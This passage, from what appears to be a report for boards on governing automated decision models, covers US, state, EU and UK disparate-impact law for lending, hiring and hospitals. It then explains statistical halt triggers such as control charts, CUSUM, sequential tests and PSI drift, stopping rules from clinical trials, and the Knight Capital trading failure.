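The CFPB bases its argument on the wording of the credit law. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under laws that mention effects, such as the ban on employment practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, but the credit law has no such phrase. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Opponents cited a 1976 Senate report stating that courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices. They also noted that the Supreme Court has allowed these claims under a section of the housing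 law that doesn't mention effects either. The CFPB answers that closely related provisions of the housing law show that Congress expected such claims, and that the credit law has nothing similar.

Courts will decide for themselves whether the Act allows disparate-impact claims, and Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether they will agree with the CFPB. Two federal appeals courts have held that it does, though neither analysed the wording closely and the Supreme Court vacated one of the decisions on other grounds. Two more assumed it without deciding. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the civil rights group National Urban League and an association of community developers sued in Massachusetts on 29 October to stop the changes. It was the second such case, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair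 Lending Rules*. If a court strikes the rule down, a lender that followed it in good faith may still have a defence for the period when it did so, because the Act protects reliance on official rules that later prove invalid.

Federal regulators are unlikely to bring these cases in the meantime. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act against many non-bank lenders, has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

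Other laws still apply, including the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that the Act allows disparate-impact claims. The claimant must show both a statistical disparity and the policy that causes it.

Some states go further. New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025 that covers employment, housing and home lending, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it in September 2026. The association says the rule lets claimants rely on census figures instead of a lender's own applicants, without showing that a gap is large or statistically meaningful (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). If that is right, a mortgage lender could stay within a limit of 0.90 and still face a claim. State law can reach other loans too. In July 2025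 the student lender Earnest paid $2.5 million to settle with Massachusetts, whose attorney general alleged that Earnest's model penalised Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average default rate at their colleges.

Lenders therefore still need to measure disparities, but the CFPB has made this slightly harder. Several commenters asked it to confirm that lenders may keep estimating applicants' race for testing. The CFPB neither confirmed nor forbade this, and said the guidance they wanted was too detailed for a regulation. The rule also stops commercial lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for a special purpose credit programme, a scheme for people who would otherwise be refused. A lender that finds a racial gap will usually have to change its model, because it can no longer offer that group a separate product.

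### American hiring and the four-fifths rule

Disparate-impact law is much more secure in hiring. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans job discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court applied Title VII to a company that required a school diploma and passing test scores, though neither had been shown to predict job performance. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so only Congress or the courts can remove it.

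The government can decline to enforce disparate impact law, however. In April 2025 an executive order told the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. That September the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints that relied on disparate impact alone. The EEOC had never brought its own case over an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), so the change matters less for AI than it might seem. Applicants must still complain to the EEOC before suing, but they can sue once it closes their complaint.

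The four-fifths rule comes from agency guidelines and has never had the force of Title VII. In 1988 four Supreme Court justices described it as no more than a rule of thumb for the courts. Even if the EEOC withdraws the guidelines, as it seems close to doing, an employer with a ratio of 0.75 could lose a case if the gap is significant and unjustified.

An employer also cannot defend a disparity at one stage of selection by pointing to a good overall result. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates for promotion passed a written test, which was 68% of the white pass rate. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that the final promotion rates did not excuse the test, because Title VII protects the individuals the test had excluded. A board should therefore apply its limit to each stage of hiring, including the AI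 screen, and not only to final offers.

The remedies also depend on whether the discrimination was intentional. For an unintended disparity, a court can order back pay and a change of practice. If the discrimination was intentional, it can also award compensatory and punitive damages of up to $300,000 per person against the largest employers. Damages for race claims under another statute are not capped.

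### Mobley v. Workday

The most important test of these rules for AI is a case against Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley sued in 2023 after employers using the software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He alleges that the software's recommendations have a disparate impact by race, age and disability. In 2024 the court let the case continue on the theory that Workday, though not the employer, had acted as the employers' agent.

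In May 2025 the court conditionally certified the age claims as a collective action, which may cover millions of applicants, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). Certification lets people join the case but does not decide whether the software discriminates. According to HR Dive, Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, and cited two appeals courts that agree. The plaintiffs were still pursuing the age claims in June.

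On 22 June Judge Rita Lin allowed most of the latest additions to the case, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She held that California's discrimination law can apply even when both the applicants and the jobs are outside California, because the alleged conduct took place at Workday's California headquarters. A Texas employer that buys from a California vendor may therefore be using a tool whose maker has to comply with that law.

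Lin also let the plaintiffs argue that the software uses signs of disability or illness, such as gaps in employment history, to reject people. An employer that sets limits only for disparities by race and sex would not detect this. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday denies the allegations and says that its tools look only at qualifications and do not make hiring decisions. The court has not yet ruled on whether the tools have a disparate impact.

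### State and city rules

Four places have gone beyond general discrimination law and written rules for automated decisions.

| Place | Rule | What it means for a limit on bias |
|---|---|---|
| California | Employment regulations in force since October 2025 apply discrimination law to automated systems. Employers must keep the related records for four years. | Courts may consider whether an employer tested for bias, how well and how recently, what it found and how it responded. |
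| Illinois | Since January 2026 employers may not use AI that has the effect of discriminating, or use zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. They must tell people when they use AI in hiring. | The ban concerns effects, so good intentions are no defence. It names no acceptable ratio. |
| New York City | Employers that use certain automated hiring tools need an independent bias audit each year and must publish the impact ratios by race and sex. | There is no pass mark, but anyone can read a poor ratio and use it in a claim under the city's general discrimination law. |
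| Colorado | A 2024 law covering lending, hiring and health care required reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Legislators postponed it to June 2026 and continued to debate a narrower replacement. | The 2024 text favoured organisations with a risk management programme. A board should check which version applies before relying on that. |

California's regulations matter most to a board considering a limit, because they make an employer's response to a test result part of the evidence. If an employer finds a ratio of 0.78, investigating and replacing the model helps its defence, while filing the report and doing nothing more probably weakens it.

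State rules may not last either. In December 2025 an executive order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order criticised Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination by name.

### Hospitals

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act applies to hospitals that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation under that section covers "patient care decision support tools", which include AI systems and simple scoring charts. Since May 2025, these hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each. Whether an effort is reasonable depends partly on the hospital's size and on what the tool's developer has told it.

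The hospital can keep these inputs, since age and sex often help a diagnosis. The regulation does not set a maximum gap between groups. If a model misses a disease more often in women than in men, the hospital should find out why and decide how to catch the cases it misses in women, perhaps by lowering the cut-off for everyone or adding a second check.

The duty to search covers only tools that use a protected characteristic as an input. It would therefore not cover the algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs by predicting their costs, because that algorithm did not use race. The regulation's general ban on discrimination could still apply to such a tool, but nobody would have to check it for discrimination. Enforcement is also likely to be light. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that individuals cannot sue over unintended racial disparities under the civil rights law on which this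 part of Section 1557 rests. That leaves such cases mostly to the government, which has decided to avoid them.

### The European Union and Britain

Under European law, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination, unless the organisation has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means to achieve it. The disparity need not be intended, and no EU directive sets a numerical threshold such as four-fifths.

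EU law bans race and sex discrimination in both hiring and services such as credit. It bans discrimination by age, disability, religion and sexual orientation only at work, although many member states go further. A bank could therefore break EU law if its hiring model produced an age gap, but not if its credit model produced the same gap.

Britain's Equality Act 2010 uses a similar test. In *Essop v. Home Office* (2017), ethnic minority civil servants had passed a promotion test at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody could say why. The UK Supreme Court held that they had to show the disadvantage but did not have to explain its cause. The employer then had to justify the test. This rule helps people bring claims about AI, because an applicant can rarely discover why a model scored one group lower.

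The British lender can probably defend the gap in approvals between its age groups. Its younger applicants default more than twice as often as its older ones, and the Act lets financial firms consider age when they assess risk, provided they use relevant information from a source they can reasonably rely on. No such exemption covers a similar gap between ethnic groups, so the lender would need to show that its model was a proportionate way to control defaults. European and British courts generally do not accept saving money alone as a justification. A board paper that rejects a fairer model only because it would cut profit by 3% is therefore riskier in London or Berlin than one that explains how many more borrowers would default.

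### Is closing a gap itself discrimination?

Critics of disparate-impact law argue that it pushes organisations into the conduct it is meant to prevent. A lender that fears a claim will watch its results by race and adjust its decisions until the results seem acceptable, so race influences who gets a loan. The Mortgage Bankers Association makes this argument against New Jersey's rule, and the CFPB made it in defence of its own rule. The CFPB quotes Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote that disparate-impact law puts "a racial thumb on the scales".

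The argument is right about some corrections. Since 1991, Title VII has expressly forbidden an employer to lower the pass mark on a screening test for one racial group, for example from 70 to 65, even if this would bring the impact ratio to exactly 1. A US lender that set a separate cut-off for each race would also be committing intentional discrimination.

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) shows that an employer can break the law by acting on a measured disparity. The city of New Haven gave firefighters a promotion exam, found that Black candidates had passed at roughly half the rate of white candidates, and threw out the results. White and Hispanic firefighters who had expected promotion sued and won. The Supreme Court agreed that the gap was large enough to start a disparate-impact claim, but held that the city could discard the results only if it had strong evidence that it would have lost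 that claim. The city had no such evidence, because the exam was related to the job and nobody had shown that an equally good alternative existed.

But the Court also said that an employer may consider, before it gives a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance. By that reasoning, an employer may compare several models during development and choose the one with the smallest gap, as long as it then scores every applicant the same way. An employer that reruns a live hiring round with another model after seeing the results is acting more like New Haven.

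Opponents of the CFPB's rule replied that the bureau had given no example of a lender that took protected characteristics into account to avoid liability. Some added that the number of loans isn't fixed, so helping one applicant doesn't harm another. This second reply is only partly convincing, because when a lender replaces one model with another, it refuses some people the old model would have approved, and in hiring the number of jobs usually is fixed. A better reply is that nobody has a right to be judged by a particular model. If two models predict equally well, the people who would have done better under the rejected one have lost an advantage they had not earned.

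That reply probably still succeeds in American courts, though with less certainty than a few years ago. The new Regulation B covers proxies designed with the intention of "advantaging" a group as well as those meant to harm one, so a lender that adds an input because it raises Black applicants' scores could face a claim. Removing an input that adds no accuracy is much safer, because the lender has a reason unrelated to race.

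British law allows more correction of disparities but still forbids quotas. An employer may prefer a candidate from an under-represented group over an equally qualified candidate, but not as a fixed policy.

### Does writing the limit down help or hurt?

Lawyers disagree about whether a company should record its disparities. A record can show that the company took care, which California's regulations expressly allow a court to consider. It can also show that the company knew about a disparity and, if it searched for fairer models, which alternative it refused to adopt.

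In the United States, knowing about a disparity is not the same as intending it. Massachusetts once gave veterans absolute preference for many public jobs, although more than 98% of its veterans were men. The Supreme Court upheld the policy in 1979 because the state had acted despite the effect on women, not because of it. That was a constitutional case, but courts use much the same idea of intent in employment claims. But a company that ignores the same breach for two years gives a jury reason to doubt its motives. Knowledge can be more costly in Britain. Tribunals there must consider other remedies before they award compensation for unintended indirect discrimination, but they have sometimes inferred intent from knowledge of the effect.

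Some companies try to avoid the problem by testing through their lawyers. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that on 29 May 2026 the court in the Workday case refused to make the company hand over its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had curated the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday had given access only to people who needed the material for that purpose, according to a passage quoted by Houston Harbaugh.

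A working limit can rarely meet those conditions. The data team has to see the ratio each month, the head of lending has to act on it, and the board has to know about breaches. A report that goes to all of them for business reasons is unlikely to be confidential legal advice. Favro's *AI Governance* contrasts the Workday order with earlier decisions, so companies should not assume that every AI test has this protection. A company that withholds its test results also generally can't use them to prove that it took care. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2012 that a court may count an employer's refusal to disclose any information about a hiring decision as one sign of discrimination.

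Failing to measure a disparity does not protect an organisation either. Workday did not have to produce its customers' applicant data because the employers own it under their contracts (CDF Labor Law, 2026). Claimants will have to seek those records from the employers, and a statistician can then quickly calculate the disparity. An employer that never measured it will have no explanation prepared.

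The case for a written limit is therefore stronger, provided the board words it as a duty to investigate and not as permission. Writing "We accept approval rates for Black applicants of up to 10% below those for white applicants" would invite lawsuits. A safer version would be "If any group's approval rate falls below 90% of the highest and the gap is statistically significant, we will find the cause within 30 days, test less harmful alternatives, and record why we changed or kept the model." The company should still review smaller gaps if someone finds an easy way to reduce them. It can ask its lawyers for separate, confidential advice on a particular breach, while the limit and the monthly figures remain ordinary business records.

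### When the rules conflict

Suppose a bank makes personal loans in Texas, mortgages in New Jersey and both in Germany, and hires staff in Chicago. It faces four different legal standards, but it can meet most of them together. Although the CFPB has removed a source of liability for disparities, the bank would break no federal rule by investigating its Texas loans as carefully as its German ones.

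The board can therefore set one investigation trigger for the whole corporate group and require every model to treat applicants alike whatever their race or sex. It should leave the remedy to each country, because a tie-break that is lawful for an employer in Britain could be unlawful for one in Chicago.

Rules on racial and ethnicity data are harder to reconcile. American lenders must ask mortgage applicants their race but generally may not ask applicants for personal loans, so they estimate it for those loans. EU privacy law restricts the use of racial data, although the AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems use it to detect and correct bias if no other data will do and they follow strict safeguards. British law allows organisations to use ethnicity data to monitor equality. The bank may have to test the same model on recorded race in one country, estimates in another and a small group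 of volunteers in a third. The board's report should show these results separately, because estimates can hide part of a gap.

An input can be acceptable in one place and hard to defend in another. For example, using employment gaps might slightly improve a hiring model but expose the bank to disability claims. If removing the input reduces accuracy only a little, the simplest course is to remove it everywhere. If it reduces accuracy a lot, the bank can run a separate model where the risk is greatest, but it then has two models to test and monitor.

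The board must also decide whether to keep its limit where the law no longer requires one. Relaxing it for personal loans in Texas might add some profit. But the bank would have to rebuild its controls if a court struck down the CFPB's rule, and it would have refused some good customers in the meantime.

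## What should trigger a halt?

A limit protects people only if someone must act when it is breached. Four kinds of result can trigger action, and they call for different responses.

| Trigger | Example | Usual response | Halt at once if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breached error limit | A screening tool misses more cases than its limit allows | Investigate at amber, halt at red | Chance is very unlikely to explain the excess |
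| Breached bias limit | One group's approval rate falls below 90% of the highest | Investigate | The gap is in severe errors, or the model is treating people differently because of race or sex |
| Warning sign | Drift, or a surge in complaints or overrides | Investigate within days | The cause turns out to be a fault that is producing wrong decisions |
| Single grave event | The tool files one patient's result under another's name | Halt | Always, until staff know whether it can happen again |

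A breached error limit is the clearest case for a halt, because the error rate measures harm directly and each further day of use adds more harm. A breached bias limit usually needs an investigation first, because a gap in approval rates doesn't show that the model's decisions are wrong, and the staff who would take over may produce a wider gap. A lender also can't lawfully halt the model for one racial group alone. A gap in severe errors is more urgent. If a tool starts to miss twice as many cancers in women as in men, the hospital should treat that as a breached error limit.

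*Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* lists warning signs that include excessive alerts and frequent overrides by staff. Unacknowledged alerts can also be a sign. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of their sepsis alerts in 2023, and attributes this as much to fatigue and workload as to the model. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate warning and stop thresholds, with suspension when safety is threatened.

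In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the alerts from Epic's sepsis model because nurses reported that there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. The share of patients who set off an alert each day was 9% or 10% for eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case and 21% three weeks after it. An amber trigger at 12% would have fired after two weeks.

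Many of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker. Wong and colleagues did not assess the model's accuracy. The halt was still reasonable, since the model only advised nurses who were already overloaded, and without it doctors could diagnose sepsis as they had before. Stopping a tool that makes the decision itself would cause more disruption.

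A single grave event should trigger a halt if a working system would never produce it, such as a result filed under the wrong name or a recommended dose ten times too high, because one such event is enough to show that something is broken. A single missed cancer, terrible as it is for the patient, does not count as a grave event here, because a tool that is working properly still misses some. The organisation should list the triggering events in advance, so that nobody has to argue about whether one case proves anything.

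### How many misses are too many?

Suppose a clinic requires its screening tool to catch 90% of cases. Each month it checks the tool's results for 200 patients who specialists have independently confirmed have the disease. A tool that just meets the requirement would miss 20 of them on average, but the number will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 4.2. The clinic sets the amber trigger about two standard deviations above 20, at 29 misses, and the red trigger about three above, at 33.

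If the tool's true sensitivity falls to 85%, the clinic should expect 30 misses a month, which is above the amber trigger but below the red one. The red trigger will fire in only about three months in ten, so the clinic will wait a little over three months for it on average. A fall to 70% would produce about 60 misses a month and set off the red trigger in the first month. The clinic can detect moderate deterioration sooner only by accepting more false alarms.

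| Red trigger | Average time between false halts | Average delay if sensitivity falls to 85% | Extra misses among checked patients during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 misses | 3 years | 1.6 months | 16 |
| 33 misses | 29 years | 3.3 months | 33 |
| 37 misses | More than 400 years | 10 months | 99 |

A false halt every three years may be worth accepting to find the fault twice as fast if a clinic has specialists ready to take over, but it may not be if a halt means that nobody gets screened. False alarms also add up across systems. A hospital with 40 such tools, each with an amber trigger at 29, would get about one false amber alarm a month even if all 40 were working perfectly, and staff who keep finding nothing wrong will start to skip the investigation.

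Checking more cases helps with both problems. With 800 confirmed cases a month, a red trigger would be 106 misses, three standard deviations above the expected 80. If sensitivity fell to 85%, the trigger would have a more than 90% chance of firing in the first month.

### Adding up the evidence

The clinic's monthly check is a simple control chart, a tool that factories developed to tell ordinary variation from a real change. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, recommend that hospitals use such charts for AI. The simplest chart treats each month separately, so three months with 28 misses each would set off neither trigger, even though together they are strong evidence that something has changed.

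One easy improvement is to count two amber months in a row as a red trigger. At 85% sensitivity, the average delay falls from 3.3 months to 2.7, but false halts happen about every 24 years instead of every 29.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, combines the results from every month. The clinic sets a reference value of 25, halfway between the 20 misses a month it expects and the 30 it wants to detect. Each month it subtracts 25 from the number of misses and adds the result to a running total, resetting the total to zero if it falls below zero. The clinic halts the tool when the total reaches 9.

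| Month | Misses | Difference from 25 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 28 | +3 | 3 |
| 3 | 27 | +2 | 5 |
| 4 | 28 | +3 | 8 |
| 5 | 26 | +1 | 9 |

No month here reaches even the amber trigger, but the CUSUM stops the tool in month 5. It gives false halts about as rarely as the red trigger at 33, but its average delay at 85% sensitivity is only about 2.5 months. The advantage is larger for smaller drops in sensitivity. At 87%, the CUSUM takes about six months and the monthly trigger about eleven. A moving average that gives recent months more weight works similarly.

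Hospitals used these charts to monitor human care long before AI. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, built one to detect a 50% rise in the odds that a newborn would have a low Apgar score, a quick rating of a baby's condition. The clinic's fall from 90% to 85% is a similar change, raising the odds of a miss by about 59%. A threshold that suits one hospital may not suit another, because the number of cases and the normal failure rate affect the chart. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, studied charts that fix the probability of a false alarm separately for each hospital and measure.

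A sequential test updates after every case. It tracks a ratio: how likely the results so far would be if the tool missed 15% of cases, divided by how likely they would be if it missed 10%. The ratio starts at 1. Each miss multiplies it by 0.15/0.10, or 1.5, and each case caught multiplies it by 0.85/0.90, or about 0.94. The clinic halts the tool if the ratio ever reaches 20. If the tool really misses only 10% of cases, the chance of that ever happening is at most 5%, however often anyone checks.

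If sensitivity is already 85% when the test starts, the product will reach 20 after about 260 cases on average, or less than six weeks. The test therefore suits a new or newly updated tool. It is much worse at catching later deterioration, because a good year drives the product so close to zero that it takes many months to recover. The CUSUM avoids this by never letting its total go below zero, but it loses the guarantee about false alarms and will halt a good tool if it runs for long enough.

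### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Medical researchers have known for decades that checking a trial's results repeatedly raises the chance of a false positive. If they analyze the data on a useless drug once, at the usual 5% significance level, that chance is 5%. If they analyze the data five times as results accumulate and stop at the first significant result, it is about 14%.

Clinical trials account for repeated looks at the data by setting a stopping boundary before the trial begins. With five looks, the boundary that Stuart Pocock proposed in 1977 requires a p-value below about 0.016 at each look, which keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5%. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's 1979 boundary starts at about 0.000005 and relaxes to about 0.04 by the last look. Trials often use the later boundary because early results rest on few patients and can easily reverse. Many trials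 also require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. A clinic should likewise require less evidence to suspend a tool than to loosen a limit.

In large trials, an independent data monitoring board reviews the interim results. Its members don't run the trial or profit from the drug, and they see the results for each treatment group, which the investigators do not. They treat the stopping boundary as a guide and also weigh side effects, data quality and evidence from elsewhere before recommending whether to continue. In 1989 the board of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial recommended stopping two drugs for irregular heartbeats because 7.7% of the patients taking them had died, compared with 3.0% of those on a placebo. Most heart specialists had expected the drugs to save lives, and investigators who shared that expectation might have waited longer to stop.

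An organisation that uses AI can copy the independence and the advance rule, but it needs less deliberation before a halt. Stopping a trial early usually ends its evidence collection permanently, whereas a clinic that halts a tool by mistake can switch it back on. That is a good reason to halt the tool automatically on a red trigger and discuss it afterwards.

### What to watch when outcomes arrive late

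While a lender waits to learn who defaults, it can check whether its applicants still resemble the people in the training data. The usual measure is the population stability index (PSI). For each band of applicants, the lender subtracts the share when it built the model from the share now, then multiplies the difference by the natural logarithm of the current share divided by the original share. The PSI is the sum of the results for all bands.

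| Predicted risk | Share when built | Share now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 35% | −0.15 × ln(0.35/0.50) = 0.0535 |
| Medium | 30% | 35% | 0.05 × ln(0.35/0.30) = 0.0077 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.0405 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.102 |

By the usual rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.10 means no substantial change, 0.10 to 0.25 a small one, and 0.25 or more a substantial one. The lender's applicants have therefore changed slightly. du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, attribute these cut-offs to Edward Lewis, who wrote a textbook on credit scoring in the 1990s. At least one regulator, the Bank of Russia, now treats a PSI above 0.25 as unacceptable, according to *The connection of the stability of the binary choice model* (2025).

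The cut-offs are not adjusted for the number of applicants or bands, though both affect PSI. With ten bands and no real change, chance produces an average PSI of roughly 9 divided by the number of applicants. That is 0.18 for 50 applicants and 0.0009 for 10,000. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring with no real change and a cut-off of 0.2. With 50 records a day, PSI exceeded the cut-off on all 30 days. With 200 records a day it did so on 1.6 days on average, and with 300 or more it never did.

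A lender can work out a better cut-off by simulation, as du Pisanie and colleagues explain. It draws thousands of random samples from the original shares, calculates the PSI of each, and sets the cut-off at the value that only 5% of them exceed. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) gives a formula for the standard error that serves the same purpose. Like a bias limit, the trigger also needs a minimum size of change, because a move from 50% to 50.5% men is highly significant in a standard test on 100,000 customers.

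Early outcomes are more informative than inputs. Feng, Phillips and colleagues suggest that a hospital whose model predicts 30-day survival could also check how well it predicts five-day survival. A lender can track missed first payments. But early outcomes can mislead. Doctors had expected the drugs in the 1989 heart trial to prevent deaths because they suppressed irregular heartbeats, but the drugs did not prevent deaths.

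The most direct method is to have people check a sample of cases. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that an AI has passed as normal, because too few people report errors with medical devices for hospitals to rely on those reports. Detecting a rise in misses this way takes a lot of reading. Suppose 0.5% of the passed X-rays hide something important and the hospital rereads 600 a month. It should expect three misses a month, and a red trigger set three standard deviations higher would be nine misses. If the rate of misses doubled, that trigger would take more than six months to fire on average. Rereading 2,400 a month would cut this to less than two months. The hospital could reduce the reading by choosing mostly X-rays that the AI only just passed, where misses are more likely, and weighting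 the results to correct for that choice.

Randomly approving a few applicants it would otherwise refuse is the closest a lender can come to auditing its refusals. Without these approvals, a change can look harmless among people whose outcomes are known while performance gets much worse for the rest, as *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) warns.

### Do drift alarms predict a loss of accuracy?

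Drift metrics such as the population stability index (PSI) are unreliable triggers, according to research from 2025 and 2026, partly because they watch only the inputs. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) found that detectors that work without outcomes did reasonably well when the inputs changed, but poorly when the outcomes did. In a recession, for example, a lender's PSI would be zero if it received the same mix of applications as before, even if twice as many borrowers defaulted.

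Drift alarms can also go off when a model is working as well as before. *CredWise* (2026) tested a default model on loans from the American platform LendingClub. The PSI for credit utilisation, the share of available credit a borrower is using, rose from 0.10 to 0.33, far above the cut-off for a substantial change. Yet the AUC was 0.71 for loans made in both 2017 and 2018. The share of flagged borrowers who defaulted fell from 35% to 26%, but mainly because fewer borrowers defaulted overall.

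A shift away from the training data can even improve accuracy. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) describes a model that predicted incomes from American census data. The model had learned only from men, but its accuracy was 9.5 percentage points higher for women than for men.

In traffic forecasting, higher drift scores did not reliably mean worse forecasts. *Severe but Harmless* (Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye, 2026) tested two general forecasting models on nine shifts, such as from weekdays to weekends. The largest deterioration over time, a 29% rise in one model's error, happened on weekends in San Diego, which had the lowest drift score of the three shifts tested on that data. Both models improved during off-peak hours, which had the highest scores. These models rescale each series before they forecast, which cancels out much of what the drift score measures. A credit model that uses income in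 pounds doesn't rescale its data this way, so drift scores may work better for it.

Hospital evidence is more encouraging. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to test a model that predicts death within two weeks. The shifts they detected without using outcomes coincided with lower accuracy. When one hospital changed how often it ordered a heart test, for example, the model's AUC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. A comparison of all the pandemic data with earlier data found no shift, but a moving 14-day window detected one in April 2020. However, the researchers chose to study changes that seemed likely to do harm, which probably makes the alarms look more reliable than they would be in daily use.

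Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, got a different result with a similar model. The model's accuracy barely fell over several years, although standard detectors kept raising alarms. Their method creates many slightly different versions of the model that all fit the original data, and raises an alarm only if the versions disagree more about new patients than they did about old ones. It gave few false alarms in that test. But when they moved a heart disease model to different hospitals, where it performed worse, the method detected the decline in only 69% of tests with 50 patients each, and this figure varied widely from run to run.

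On this evidence, a drift alarm should be an amber trigger. Staff should respond by checking a sample of recent cases within days and using the findings to decide whether to halt the system. The absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that the system is working properly, so a drift measure can't replace the checks on outcomes.

### When a correct warning looks like a mistake

In medicine, even complete and prompt outcome data can wrongly trigger a halt, because the more predicted cases doctors prevent, the worse the model appears to perform. Suppose a model flags 100 patients as likely to develop sepsis, 60 of whom would develop it without treatment, and misses another 20 who also develop it. Its true sensitivity is 60 out of 80, or 75%. If doctors act on the warnings and prevent half of the 60 cases, the records show sepsis in 30 flagged patients and 20 unflagged ones, so sensitivity appears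 to be 30 out of 50, or 60%. A hospital with a minimum of 70% would halt the model, even though doctors had used its warnings to prevent 30 cases of sepsis.

Conversely, if doctors withdraw treatment from patients who a model predicts will die, more of them will die, and the model will appear more accurate than it is.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) show in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* that judging the model only on untreated patients distorts overall measures such as the error rate or the AUC, because the model rated most of those patients low-risk. They propose checking outcomes among untreated patients with the same predicted risk. Among those with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20% should fall ill.

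That comparison works if, among patients with the same score, doctors' choices about whom to treat are unrelated to who would have fallen ill. Often they are related, because doctors have information that the model lacks. If they treat the sicker half of the 20% group, perhaps only 14% of the rest will fall ill. The hospital can still use that figure as long as doctors keep choosing in the same way, because a rise from 14% to 20% would show that something had changed. But if doctors come to trust the model and treat nearly everyone it flags, the hospital may take longer to detect a problem because too few untreated patients remain to reveal it.

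Feng, Gossmann and colleagues tried their method, a form of CUSUM, on a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the method raised an alarm for a version of the model that nobody had updated, while a continually retrained version stayed accurate.

The statistically cleanest remedy is to hide the warnings for a random group of patients and see what happens to them. That is hard to defend once doctors believe the warnings save lives, but a hospital can do it in the weeks before a tool goes live, when nobody is acting on the warnings. Afterwards, it should record who received treatment because of a warning. If measured sensitivity falls while early treatment rises and sepsis deaths drop, staff should check whether treatment is preventing the cases the model correctly predicted before concluding that the model has failed.

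## Who may shut the system down, and what takes over?

A red trigger is useful only if someone can stop the system and another process, the fallback, is ready to take over its decisions. Shutdown authority is the assigned power to order a shutdown without first getting anyone else's consent. Stock trading has the most developed rules on stopping automated systems, because a faulty trading program can cripple a firm within an hour.

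### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 it made unintended trades that cost it more than $460 million. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

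In the days before, Knight had installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to the exchanges. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched it on. A change in 2005 had also disabled the part that stopped Power Peg from sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares.

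At about 8.01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system began sending staff 97 emails citing the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not usually read them. After the market opened, the eighth server turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in about 45 minutes.

Senior staff saw the unwanted shares piling up as trading began. The account that held them had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. Its monitoring screen did not display the limits, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for halting the system. The technology staff tried to repair it while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which set off Power Peg on those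 servers too.

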